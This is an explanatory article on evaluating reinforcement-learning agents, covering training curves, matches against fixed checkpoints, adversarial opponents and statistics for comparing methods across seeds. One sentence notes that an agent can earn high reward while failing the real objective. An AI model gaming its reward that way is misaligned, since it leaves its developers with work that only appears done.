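# How to evaluate reinforcement-learning agents: training curves, matches against other agents, and adversarial tests

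## What is measured when a trained agent is evaluated

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward based on the consequences, and a learning procedure adjusts the program so that it tends to earn more reward next time. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go, chess and poker, to control robots, and to improve language models after their first round of training on text.

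The easiest way to evaluate a trained agent is to look at its scores from training. An evaluator can also test it against chosen opponents or under chosen conditions, or search for an opponent or disturbance that defeats it. Each method estimates a different quantity, and it is easy to mistake one for another. The methods can give very different results for the same agent. For example, Go programs stronger than any human have lost most of their games against opponents that amateurs can beat.

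### Agent, policy, episode, return

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard description. An agent interacts with an environment, which is everything outside the agent that responds to it. In Go, the environment is the board and the other player; for a walking robot, it is the floor and the motors; for a chatbot, it is the user. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then changes in response, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number and may well be zero. The rule the agent uses to choose actions is called its policy. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters.

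An episode is one complete run from a starting point to an end, such as a game, an attempt to cross a room, or a conversation. Episodes can differ in length. In Murphy's example of a conversation with a chatbot, the length depends on the replies from both sides.

The return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects in one episode. Many researchers weight later rewards less, using a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

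$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward at the first step, $r_1$ the reward at the next, and so on. With $\gamma = 1$ this is the plain sum. With $\gamma = 0.99$, Murphy calculates, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and about 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent gains a little by reaching the reward sooner. In tasks where a short delay doesn't matter, designers sometimes add a discount only because it helps learning. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) advises reporting the undiscounted return in that case, because the discount is then part of the learning method, not the task.

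### From random behaviour to a checkpoint

A training run usually begins with random parameters, so the policy's first actions are close to random. The learning algorithm lets the policy act for a while and records its observations, actions and rewards. It then changes the parameters so that actions that led to high returns become more likely. The updated policy acts in the environment to collect new data, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times.

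Patterson and colleagues point out that the agent generates its own training data, and that the quality of the data depends on what the agent has already learned. A policy that finds a reward early by chance will see different situations from one that does not.

The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current policy. A long run can produce hundreds of checkpoints, and "the trained agent" is in practice whichever one somebody picked. The last checkpoint is not always the best. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) note in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that performance can rise and fall within a run, so engineers using an unstable algorithm have to save and test checkpoints more often to catch its peak.

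In games, the environment contains another player, which the designers have to supply. They usually do this through self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as an agent playing against copies or past versions of itself. The opponent improves as the agent does. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), on a card game, describes this as a moving curriculum, with weak opponents early and stronger ones later. A variant draws the opponents from checkpoints saved earlier in the same run. Many of these games are zero-sum, which means that the players' payoffs always add up to zero, as when a win counts +1 and a loss −1. In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, where both sides have the same options, a policy playing an exact copy of itself averages zero throughout training, so its average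 score in the training log doesn't show whether it has improved.

### Would a new run do as well, or how will this agent behave?

Evaluating an agent can mean evaluating the training method or the particular checkpoint it produced. A researcher with a new training method wants to know whether the method works, and therefore whether another run would do as well. A company about to put a particular checkpoint into a warehouse robot wants to know what that checkpoint will do.

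Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to one laboratory rat in a maze, and an algorithm with all its settings fixed to a subspecies, which produces many individuals that resemble each other but still differ. Agents differ mainly because of their random starting parameters and their experience, which varies with chance events in the environment and with the agent's own choices. In a simulation, the experimenter can control both causes through the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices.

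*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) treats an algorithm's performance on an environment as a random variable, and each run of the entire training procedure gives one sample of it. If a team trains one agent and tests the final checkpoint for a thousand episodes, it has a thousand samples of how that checkpoint behaves but only one sample of the algorithm's performance. Testing the checkpoint for more episodes would not add another sample of the algorithm's performance.

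*Reinforcement Learning for Execution under Dynamic Fees in a Closed-Loop DEX Simulator* (2026) studies a trading agent for a simulated crypto exchange. It states that its error bars show how the results of one frozen checkpoint vary across simulated market shocks, not how results would vary if someone retrained the agent.

A single policy's return also varies from one episode to the next, because of chance in the environment or in the policy's choice of actions. In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) object that the usual practice of reporting only the average hides this spread. A policy that returns 50 every time has the same average as one that returns 0 half the time and 100 the other half, but most people would probably prefer the first for a task such as driving a forklift. Flageat and colleagues recommend a score that reduces the average according to the spread,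 with the user choosing the size of the penalty.

Sometimes an evaluator can answer only one of the two questions. *CORE-RL* (2026) deals with a customer who receives a finished policy as a black box, with no access to its parameters or training configuration. The customer can learn a good deal about how the policy behaves, but not whether it came from a lucky training run.

### Three quantities

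An examiner could test a driver who has taken the same route to work for a year in three ways: ride along on that route, pick roads at random from a map of the whole country, or choose the road, hour and weather to try to cause mistakes. The driver's skill is the same in each test, but the scores may differ widely.

The same distinction applies to a policy, usually written $\pi$. Let $c$ be the conditions of an episode, meaning everything fixed before it begins, such as the level of a video game, the road surface, or the opponent. Let $R(\pi, c)$ be the policy's expected return under those conditions, which is its average return over the chance events that remain once $c$ is fixed.

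**Training return** is the average under the conditions of training:

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{train}}}\left[R(\pi, c)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and $c \sim p_{\text{train}}$ means that each condition is weighted by how often it occurs in training. The formula follows *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which defines expected return over a distribution of conditions and separates the training conditions from the test conditions. A high training return supports the claim that the policy does well on average, as long as the same conditions keep occurring in the same proportions. That may be all anyone needs to know about a machine that will only do one job in one fixed setting.

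**Test return** is the average over conditions that the evaluator has stated:

$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{test}}}\left[R(\pi, c)\right]$$

Only the distribution has changed. For a self-driving car, $p_{\text{test}}$ might cover other towns, weather and road surfaces, to use some of the survey's examples. For a game-playing agent, it is a list of opponents with a weight for each. The result is again an average, and it holds only for that distribution. An agent that always beats 15 of 20 equally weighted opponents and always loses to the other five has a win rate of 75%. Adding 20 weak opponents that it always beats raises the rate to 87.5%, though the agent has not changed. A test return is therefore close to meaningless without a description of the test distribution.

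**Worst-case return** is the lowest result that any allowed condition can force:

$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{c \in \mathcal{U}} R(\pi, c)$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of conditions that the evaluator allows, and $\min$ selects the one where the policy does worst, regardless of how often it occurs in ordinary use. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) studies the case where $\mathcal{U}$ is a set of possible rules for how the environment responds to actions, such as every rule consistent with a limited set of past measurements. A lowest value exists whenever $\mathcal{U}$ is compact, which here means that it is closed, or includes its own boundary. Otherwise the return may approach a floor without reaching it. The evaluation can be seen as a zero-sum game in which a second player, traditionally called "Nature", chooses the conditions to minimize the return.

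When the second player is a real opponent, $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of policies that the opponent may use, and the one that lowers the tested policy's return the most is a best response to it. The tested policy's exploitability is the amount a best response gains beyond the value of the game under perfect play. In large games nobody can check every possible opponent, so researchers train one to approximate a best response. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does this for an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The agent learned by self-play, against a policy that kept changing, whereas the trained opponent plays against one fixed checkpoint of the agent and is trained only to exploit its weaknesses.

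A high worst-case return would support the strongest claim, that nothing in $\mathcal{U}$ can push the average result below a certain floor, but it is also the hardest to establish. A single opponent that holds the agent to a 10% win rate proves that the worst case is 10% or lower. A search that finds no such opponent proves much less, since a better search might have found one. The floor also applies only to what is in $\mathcal{U}$, so the agent could do worse in conditions outside it.

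### How the three can disagree

A small example from Grand-Clément shows the disagreement in exact numbers. In a version shortened to ten rounds, an agent chooses between two corridors in each round. One leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and the rewarding corridor stays the same throughout the episode. In training, it was always the left one. In the test distribution, left and right are equally likely, and the allowed set contains both.

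| Policy | Training return | Test return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Toss a coin every round | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Toss a coin once, then use what the first round revealed | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

"Always go left" has the highest training return of the three policies, but its test return is the same as that of coin-tossing, and in the worst case it collects nothing. The last policy loses half a point on average in the first round and nothing after that, whichever corridor is good. It adapts within an episode while its parameters stay fixed, so an agent may still respond to what it finds when learning is switched off for a test.

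Averages are especially poor at revealing rare failures. If an agent wins every game except in one kind of position, and that position turns up once in a thousand games, its win rate is 99.9%. But an opponent who knows how to reach that position can do so in every game. This weakness matters if the agent will ever meet someone with a reason to look for it.

Chan and colleagues measure risk by averaging the lowest slice of a policy's returns. With 100 episodes and a slice of 5%, that is the mean of the five worst episodes. This measures how badly things can go by chance under given conditions, unlike the worst-case return, for which someone has deliberately chosen conditions that hurt the policy.

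All three quantities describe a single trained policy. To evaluate an algorithm, the evaluator has to train several policies with it from different seeds, compute the chosen quantity for each, and report how the results vary. This applies to the worst case as well as the averages, because an opponent that beats one checkpoint reveals a weakness that other training runs may not share.

All three also count reward, which captures only what the designers managed to write down. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, treats a reward as a training signal and a metric as a claim about performance, and warns that an agent can earn high reward while failing the real objective. $R$ in the formulas can be something other than the training reward, so an evaluator who cares about collisions can, and often should, count collisions instead.

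## Reading the training curve

Plots of the training log are usually the first evidence anyone has about an agent. They take almost no extra computation, since the agent has to play the logged episodes anyway to learn. But many of the numbers measure the learning process rather than how well a particular checkpoint plays, and some are easy to misread.

### What the log contains

The *Logger* page of the manual for Stable-Baselines3, a widely used training library, shows a sample log from a run that had reached 77,824 steps. The average return was −227 over recent training episodes and −157 in a separate evaluation. Episodes averaged 200 steps in both. The log also lists about a dozen figures on how the networks were learning.

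Return should rise during a successful run, but a rising return alone doesn't prove progress at the real task. In games, the log often also includes a win rate, which depends on the opponent.

How to read episode length depends on the task. Longer episodes show improvement when a robot is learning to stay upright, but not when it is learning to leave a maze, where they mean it is getting slower. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes language models whose answers kept getting longer while the share of correct answers stayed level. This happened because the loss was averaged in a way that favoured long correct answers over short ones.

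Policy entropy measures how random the agent's choices are. If the policy gives action $a$ the probability $\pi(a)$ in some situation, its entropy there is

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln \pi(a)$$

The entropy $H$ is 1.39 when four actions are equally likely, and 0.17 when one has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each. Entropy normally falls as the agent settles on actions that work. *Using TensorBoard to Observe Training*, a guide to the training toolkit from the game-engine company Unity, says the fall should be slow. A fast fall suggests that the agent stopped trying other actions before it found a good one.

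Verma considers entropy the most useful early warning when training language models, and suggests intervening if it stays below 0.10 for about ten updates. That threshold comes from Verma's own runs and may not suit a task with a different set of actions. Stable-Baselines3 logs the negative of the entropy, so its curve rises as the policy becomes less random.

Many algorithms also train a value function, which predicts the return still to come from each situation. The value loss measures the error in these predictions. Unity expects this loss to rise while the agent is learning, then fall once the reward settles. A value loss near zero from the start can mean that the agent never finds any reward. Its return is then always zero, so a value function that always predicts zero makes no error.

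Explained variance puts the same error on a fixed scale, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than a constant guess. It is 0.999 in the sample log, so the value function predicts the policy's returns accurately, but a bad policy's returns can be just as predictable as a good one's.

The log also records how far each update moved the policy. KL divergence compares the action probabilities before and after the update, and is zero if they are identical. The sample run used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that discourages large changes by ignoring, or "clipping", any gain from moving an action's probability beyond a set limit. The clip fraction measures how often this happened, which was about a quarter of the time in this run. If either number spikes, the return may be about to drop. If both are close to zero and the return is flat, the policy has probably stopped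 changing.

Verma tracks a different KL divergence, the one between the current model and the model before reinforcement learning began. It measures total drift over the run, so Verma's suggested ceiling of about 0.5 can't be compared with the sample log's 0.038, which covers a single update.

### Why a falling loss does not mean better play

Policy-gradient algorithms favour high-return actions by reducing a loss, which in the simplest version is

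$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i \ln \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded steps, $a_i$ is the action the agent took in situation $s_i$, and $G_i$ is the return of that episode.

In policy optimization, a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a better policy. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on the subject, describes two differences from training a network to label photographs, where the photographs stay the same and a lower loss means better labelling of them. First, the training data change whenever the policy does. Second, the loss is built only so that, at the current parameters, a small step that lowers it tends to raise the expected return. It doesn't estimate that return, and lowering it further on the same data can ruin the policy.

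Suppose that at one step the agent chooses between two equally good actions, in episodes that return 10. If it picks each half the time, the average of $\ln \pi$ is −0.69 and the step contributes 6.9 to the average loss. If the policy drifts to picking one of them 90% of the time, the contribution roughly halves to 3.3, although the return is still 10. If the agent instead keeps choosing evenly but plays better elsewhere, so that its episodes return 20, the contribution doubles to 13.9 even though the agent has improved.

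Most current programs subtract the value function's prediction from the return before computing this loss, which keeps the loss close to zero. It is −0.004 in the sample log, and according to the Stable-Baselines3 documentation, its value "does not have much meaning".

A loss of exactly zero can mislead too. In the method Verma used, a language model answers each question several times and learns from the differences in score within the group. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the loss is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. In one mathematics run, the loss was zero on 70% of steps, but the model still learned steadily from the others. When the reward is flat, Verma checks what share of the groups had identical scores. If most did, the model is getting almost no signal. If the scores were mixed, it may only need more time, since Verma's reward curves trailed the models'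 real progress by roughly 50 to 100 steps.

### Return during learning and frozen evaluation

Exploration is one likely reason the sample run scored −227 in training and −157 in evaluation. During training, most algorithms add some randomness to the agent's actions so that it can discover better ones. For example, suppose a policy can walk a 100-step ledge perfectly, but any random action makes it fall. If each action in training has a 1% chance of being random, the policy will complete about 37% of its training episodes ($0.99^{100}$). It will complete all of its episodes when the evaluator switches the randomness off.

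The training figure is also out of date. Stable-Baselines3 averages it over the last 100 episodes by default, which is 20,000 steps at 200 steps per episode. The run collected 77,824 steps in 19 rounds, or 4,096 per round, so the average mixes episodes from about five successive versions of the policy. If the agent is improving, the older versions pull the average down.

Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* calls the training curve a good proxy for the agent's performance, but one that underestimates it. This is often true, but the curve can also overestimate performance, for example when the training tasks are easier than the test tasks.

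Frozen evaluation avoids both problems by testing one saved policy at a time, at regular intervals during the run:

1. Fix the test conditions before training starts, including the levels, opponents, time limit and reward. Use a separate copy of the environment. Check its wrappers, which are pieces of code that sit around an environment and change what goes in or out. Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper* warns that they can alter rewards and episode lengths. If a wrapper ends the episode whenever the player loses a life, for instance, an agent that scores 400 points over five lives may appear in the results as averaging 80.
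2. Disable learning. The parameters must not change during the test, and neither should any running averages that the program uses to rescale observations.
3. Choose how the policy will act. It can draw its actions at random from its own probabilities, or always take the most likely one, which is known as acting greedily. Then keep to that choice for every checkpoint.
4. Run a set number of complete episodes, decided in advance, and record every result as well as the average.
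5. Save the checkpoint together with its results and the test settings, so that someone else can repeat the test.

Greedy play often scores higher, and Stable-Baselines3 recommends trying it, but it can ruin a policy that needs to be unpredictable. A player who picks rock, paper and scissors equally often can't be exploited, but the greedy version always makes the same choice and loses every game to anyone who notices. It is safest to test the agent the way people will use it. The Go program in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) sampled its moves at random both in training and in the games that tracked its progress, but played greedily against people online, so its progress curve measures a somewhat different player from the one those people faced.

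For language models, how the model answers during evaluation can reverse a result. Verma reports that one model beat its starting version by 16.7 points with greedy answers but lost to it by 23.6 points when both could write out their reasoning first.

Stable-Baselines3 suggests 5 to 20 episodes per evaluation, which is enough to notice a collapse but too few to rank similar checkpoints. Verma calculates that an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points when measured on 36 questions and 4.4 points when measured on 500. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on a small set of trivia questions and 55.6% on a larger one. An evaluator who tests many checkpoints on few episodes and reports the highest score will tend to overstate the agent's performance.

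Mistakes in the test settings can look like a failure of training. In one case Verma describes, the training and test programs laid out the prompt differently, so the reward rose while the test score fell. The model made many formatting errors in the test and none in training, which pointed to the cause.

### Smoothing, bonus rewards and curricula

Raw returns vary widely between episodes, so researchers usually plot a moving average. The learning curves in *EnvPool* (2022), for example, use a window of ten points. Smoothing makes a trend easier to see but hides sudden failures. If an agent's return drops from a steady 200 to 0, a 100-episode average will still be 180 ten episodes later. Plotting the raw values faintly behind the average shows the drop immediately.

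Designers often add bonus rewards to guide learning, such as a "curiosity" bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. This bonus tends to shrink as the environment becomes familiar. An agent might earn 2 points from the task and 8 in bonuses early in training, then 6 from the task and 1 in bonuses later. Its total falls from 10 to 7 while its task score triples. An evaluator should judge the agent on the task reward alone, which Unity's toolkit logs separately from the bonuses.

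A curriculum changes the difficulty of the tasks as the agent learns, which can make the curve fall while the agent gets better:

| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Share of hard tasks in training | Success in the training log | Success on an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 30% | 20% | 78% | 60% |
| Late | 95% | 40% | 80% | 51% | 67.5% |

The agent improved on both kinds of task, but the training log shows a drop of 27 points because most of its later attempts were at hard tasks. *Evaluation*, a guide for people who train agents with curricula, recommends regular tests on tasks drawn with equal probability, ideally from a set that the agent never trains on. Plotting the current difficulty next to the return, as Unity's toolkit does, also helps.

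### Short episodes finish first

To save time, training programs run many copies of the environment in parallel. When an episode ends in one copy, that copy usually starts a new episode automatically. *GEM* (2025), a set of environments for language-model agents, calls this autoreset. Autoreset is convenient for collecting data, but it can bias an evaluation.

Suppose half of an agent's episodes are failures that last 10 steps and return 1, and half are successes that last 100 steps and return 10. Its true average return is 5.5. An evaluator runs 20 episodes in parallel and keeps the first ten results. If ten of the episodes are failures, they all finish at step 10 while the successes are still running, so the evaluator reports an average return of 1.

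The evaluator can avoid this by deciding in advance how many episodes each copy will contribute, then waiting for all of them. One episode from each of the 20 copies gives ten failures and ten successes, and the average is 5.5. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.evaluation* divides the episodes among the copies as evenly as it can. For ten episodes and four copies, it sets quotas of two, two, three and three, and it ignores any extra episodes from copies that finish early.

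This bias fades in a long training log, because the long episodes eventually finish too. But it persists if each copy always runs the same level. For example, one copy might run a level that ends after 10 steps with a return of 1, while another runs a level that ends after 100 steps with a return of 10. After 1,000 steps per copy, the log holds 100 short episodes and 10 long ones. Their average return is 1.8, although the average over the two levels is 5.5.

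The bias lowers the score in these examples because the short episodes are failures. In a maze, the bias would raise the score because the quickest episodes are the successes.

### Why the self-play curve stays flat

*PyTAG* (2024), which trained agents on tabletop games by self-play, found that most win rates stayed close to 50% and showed little about progress. A flat line can come from three different kinds of run. If the agent improves, so does its opponent, and neither gains an advantage. If learning stalls, two equally weak players split their games. The agent may also cycle through strategies, for example from always playing rock to always playing paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it but does no better than even against a copy of itself.

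Training against slightly older checkpoints can lift the win rate above 50%, but that measures the agent's gain over those recent versions, not its overall skill. An agent that circles through the same few strategies, each beating the one before, would win every game without getting better overall.

Draws complicate this further. In PyTAG's tic-tac-toe runs, the win rate fell almost to zero as the agents got better, because good players tie. Games with a separate score can be more informative. In Diamant, a treasure-collecting game, scores rose as the agents learned.

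The reward curve can also fail to show that agents have learned new skills. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Over hundreds of millions of episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. The seekers then learned to ride on top of a box to reach the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking every box first. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered this defence, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock everything. Baker and colleagues tracked progress by measuring how far the agents moved objects and how many they locked.

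Something similar can happen when language models train each other. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) studies a system in which one role proposes problems and the other solves them, and reports that reward can improve steadily while the complexity of the problems becomes unstable or degenerate.

### Matches against fixed old checkpoints

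The usual remedy is to save some checkpoints and keep testing the newest policy against them. These opponents never change, so a lasting rise in the win rate means the agent has become better at beating them. Ding (2026) did this for simulated badminton in *ShuttleArena*, with 200 rallies against each of 30 checkpoints from earlier and later in training. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but Ding warns that a policy can improve against current opponents while getting worse against an older style.

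The matches also showed that, across five seeds, agents trained mainly against recent checkpoints stopped improving after about 3 million steps. Agents that switched at that point to a wider mix of old and new opponents kept improving until 5 or 6 million.

Once an agent wins every game against an old checkpoint, more games against that checkpoint can't measure further progress. Checkpoints from the same run may also share weaknesses that none of them has learned to exploit. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) reduced this second problem by drawing opponents from eight separate runs. At each test, an agent played 16 games against opponents from each run, or 128 in total.

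Beating an ancestor also doesn't show that a change to the training method helped. *The Predictive--Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026) compared a modified training method with a baseline on GuanDan, a Chinese card game, using ten pairs of runs that began from the same frozen parent. Both methods produced agents that improved against the parent, but when the paired agents played each other, the modified method had no lasting lead. A team that tested only the new method against the parent might easily have credited it with gains that ordinary training would also have produced.

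An opponent from outside the run gives a more independent reference. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tested three late checkpoints against the chess program Stockfish 13, with 100 games per match. When the agent searched 64 times per move, successive checkpoints scored 31.0%, 31.5% and 33.0%. With 400 searches per move and a stronger setting of Stockfish, they scored 51.5%, 52.0% and 44.0%. Chance typically moves a 100-game score by about 4 percentage points, so neither the small rise in the first set nor the final drop in the second is good evidence that the agent changed. A longer series of tests gives stronger evidence. Over 9.2 hours of further training, the average rating from the last 14 tests was only 3 rating points above that from the first 14, equivalent to about 0.4 percentage points in an even match. Training had nearly stopped improving results against this opponent,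 though the agent may still have been improving against others.

### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Possible causes | Check that distinguishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Return is flat and entropy is near zero | The agent has solved the task, or has settled too early on a poor strategy | Compare the frozen score with the best known score; resume from an earlier checkpoint with more exploration |
| Return and value loss both stay at zero | The agent never finds a reward, or the logging is broken | Run a hand-written policy that is sure to earn reward, and see whether the log records it |
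| Training return falls but the frozen score holds steady | Harder tasks, smaller bonuses, or more exploration | Plot task reward separately for each difficulty level, alongside the exploration setting |
| Training return and frozen score drop suddenly together | An update that moved the policy too far, or a change in the environment | Look for a KL spike just before the drop; test the previous checkpoint in the current environment |
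| Frozen score is far below the training return | Different test settings, an unsuitable choice of greedy play, or harder test tasks | Start from the training settings and change one at a time |
| Evaluation score changes with the number of parallel copies | Short episodes counted too often, or chance | Give each copy a fixed quota of episodes and repeat with more episodes |
| Self-play win rate stays near 50% | Improvement, a stall, or circling | Play the newest policy against several fixed old checkpoints and an outside opponent |

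## Deciding whether one training method beats another

Frozen evaluation measures one checkpoint from one run. If method A's checkpoint scores 520 and method B's scores 480, A may be the better method, or its run may have been luckier. The only way to find out is to train several agents with each method, and many published comparisons train too few agents.

### Why identical settings give different results

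Runs with different seeds differ in their starting parameters and their experience, and these differences can be large enough to mislead a comparison.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, with the same settings and different seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves looked like those of different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the variation inside each group, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Most researchers would report a difference like that as real. The result shows that five seeds can mislead, but it doesn't show how often they do, because this is only one of 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five.

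*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep reinforcement-learning paper in Henderson and colleagues' review had used five or fewer seeds, so five was not a small number at the time.

Results also depend on the implementation. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. A claim to have beaten TRPO therefore means little if readers don't know which implementation was used.

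Even the same seed may not reproduce a run, because graphics processors can do the same calculation in a slightly different order each time, which changes the rounding. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained an Atari-playing algorithm 100 times, then repeated all 100 runs with the same seeds. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studied such sources of randomness one at a time. Removing them helps with debugging but doesn't show which method is better, because users also want to know how a method performs with other seeds.

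### A hundred runs of five algorithms

Agarwal and colleagues also measured how far results from a few runs can be trusted. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which an agent gets 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, to learn each game. Researchers rescale the scores so that a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1, then usually report the median across games. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs per game.

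"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" trained five algorithms 100 times on each game in the Atari 100k benchmark. It then repeatedly sampled smaller sets of these runs to simulate separate published experiments. The median scores varied so much between samples that the published order of two of the algorithms, DER and OTR, may well have been the wrong way round. A stable median required about 50 to 100 runs per game.

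Small samples also biased the median. For SPR, another of the five algorithms, the typical median from five runs differed by 0.03 from the median from 100 runs. That difference is more than a third of SPR's average lead over a rival algorithm.

In another test, the team compared two sets of runs of the same algorithm after raising all the scores in one set by a fixed percentage. Using medians, they needed 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement reliably and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. The whole study used between 2,400 and 3,600 days of processor time. Few teams have the computing power for that many runs, so they need ways to learn more from a handful.

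### Scores that report the maximum

Some of the published differences came from how the agents were scored. The paper that introduced CURL, one of the five algorithms, tested each agent ten times during training and reported the highest result. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its results were far above the published figures for CURL. With both scored by the same rule, DER was very probably better, although the literature had ranked it lower.

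The highest of several noisy test scores tends to overstate a policy's performance. Suppose a policy's true average score stays at 100 throughout training, and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The average of ten tests will be close to 100, but the highest of the ten will typically be about 115. The overestimate is larger for methods that are tested more often or have less stable results.

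The same thing happens when researchers pick the best settings separately for each game. The reported results for an algorithm called SUNRISE used the best of eight configurations for each game. Agarwal and colleagues ran DER with eight identical configurations and kept the best result for each game, and this alone accounted for much of SUNRISE's reported advantage.

Users can reasonably train several agents and keep the best one, but the selection is then part of the method. To evaluate "train ten agents and keep the best", a researcher has to repeat that whole procedure several times and do the same for the competing method. It is also better to select the agent on one set of test episodes and report its score on another.

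### The interquartile mean

A plain mean over many games can depend heavily on one or two of them. The median avoids this, but it uses only the middle of the list and so needs many runs. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a compromise, the interquartile mean:

1. Rescale the scores so that they are comparable across games.
2. Pool the scores from every run on every game. Five runs on 26 games give 130 scores.
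3. Sort them, and discard the lowest quarter and the highest quarter.
4. Average the rest.

Take these eight scores:

0.02, 0.55, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.70, 2.10

The mean of the eight scores is 0.73, which is higher than seven of them. The interquartile mean leaves out the two lowest scores (0.02 and 0.55) and the two highest (0.70 and 2.10), and the average of the remaining four is 0.61. If the top run had scored 0.75 instead of 2.10, the mean would have dropped to 0.56, but the interquartile mean would still be 0.61.

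The median is also 0.61 here. But the interquartile mean uses half of the scores, so it usually varies less between experiments, and Agarwal and colleagues could detect a given improvement with far fewer runs using it.

But the interquartile mean also ignores failures, as long as they make up no more than a quarter of the scores. The run that scored 0.02 learned almost nothing, but the interquartile mean would be the same if it had scored 0.50. Agarwal and colleagues suggest also reporting the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. With a target of 1.0, the gap for these eight runs is 0.41. It would be 0.35 if the failed run had scored 0.50.

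### The stratified bootstrap interval

All of these summaries would change if the evaluator trained a new set of agents. A bootstrap interval estimates by how much, using the existing runs as a stand-in for all the runs the method could have produced. A stratified bootstrap resamples each game's runs separately, so every game keeps its original number of runs.

1. For each game, draw as many scores as there are runs, with replacement. This means that the same score can come up more than once, and others not at all.
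2. Pool the drawn scores and calculate the interquartile mean.
3. Repeat these two steps many times. Agarwal and colleagues used 50,000 repetitions.
4. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval.

Suppose the eight scores above came from four runs on each of two games:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 2.10 | 0.02, 0.58, 0.62, 0.70 | 0.61 |
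| One redraw | 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 2.10 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.62, 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Another redraw | 0.60, 0.65, 2.10, 2.10 | 0.58, 0.62, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.67 |

After thousands of redraws, the middle 95% of the values in the last column form the interval. If the evaluator repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true value.

The method still needs enough runs. On Atari 100k, it worked well with ten runs per game, but its confidence intervals were too narrow with three. An interval for the mean on a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs, because there were no results from other games to pool.

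To compare two methods, the evaluator should calculate an interval for the difference between their averages, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is distinguishable from zero. Suppose one method averages 100 and the other 110, each with a margin of 6. Their intervals overlap between 104 and 106, but the margin on the difference is about 8.5 ($6\sqrt{2}$), which is smaller than the difference of 10.

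To measure how consistently one method beats another, rather than by how much, Agarwal and colleagues calculate the probability that a run of one beats a run of the other on a randomly chosen task. When they checked published claims of improvement on Procgen, a set of 16 games, many of these probabilities were only 50% to 70%. For one claimed improvement, the probability was between 40% and 50%, no better than chance.

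### Uncertainty about the average and spread between runs

An interval around an average describes how well the evaluator knows that average. It doesn't describe how much one run differs from another. The two are easy to confuse because both often appear as a shaded band around a learning curve. If $s$ is the standard deviation between $n$ runs, the standard error of their mean is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

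If the standard deviation across runs is $s = 300$, the standard error of the mean is 100 after nine runs and 30 after a hundred. The extra runs don't make individual runs less varied, so the result for someone who trains a single agent still has a standard deviation of 300.

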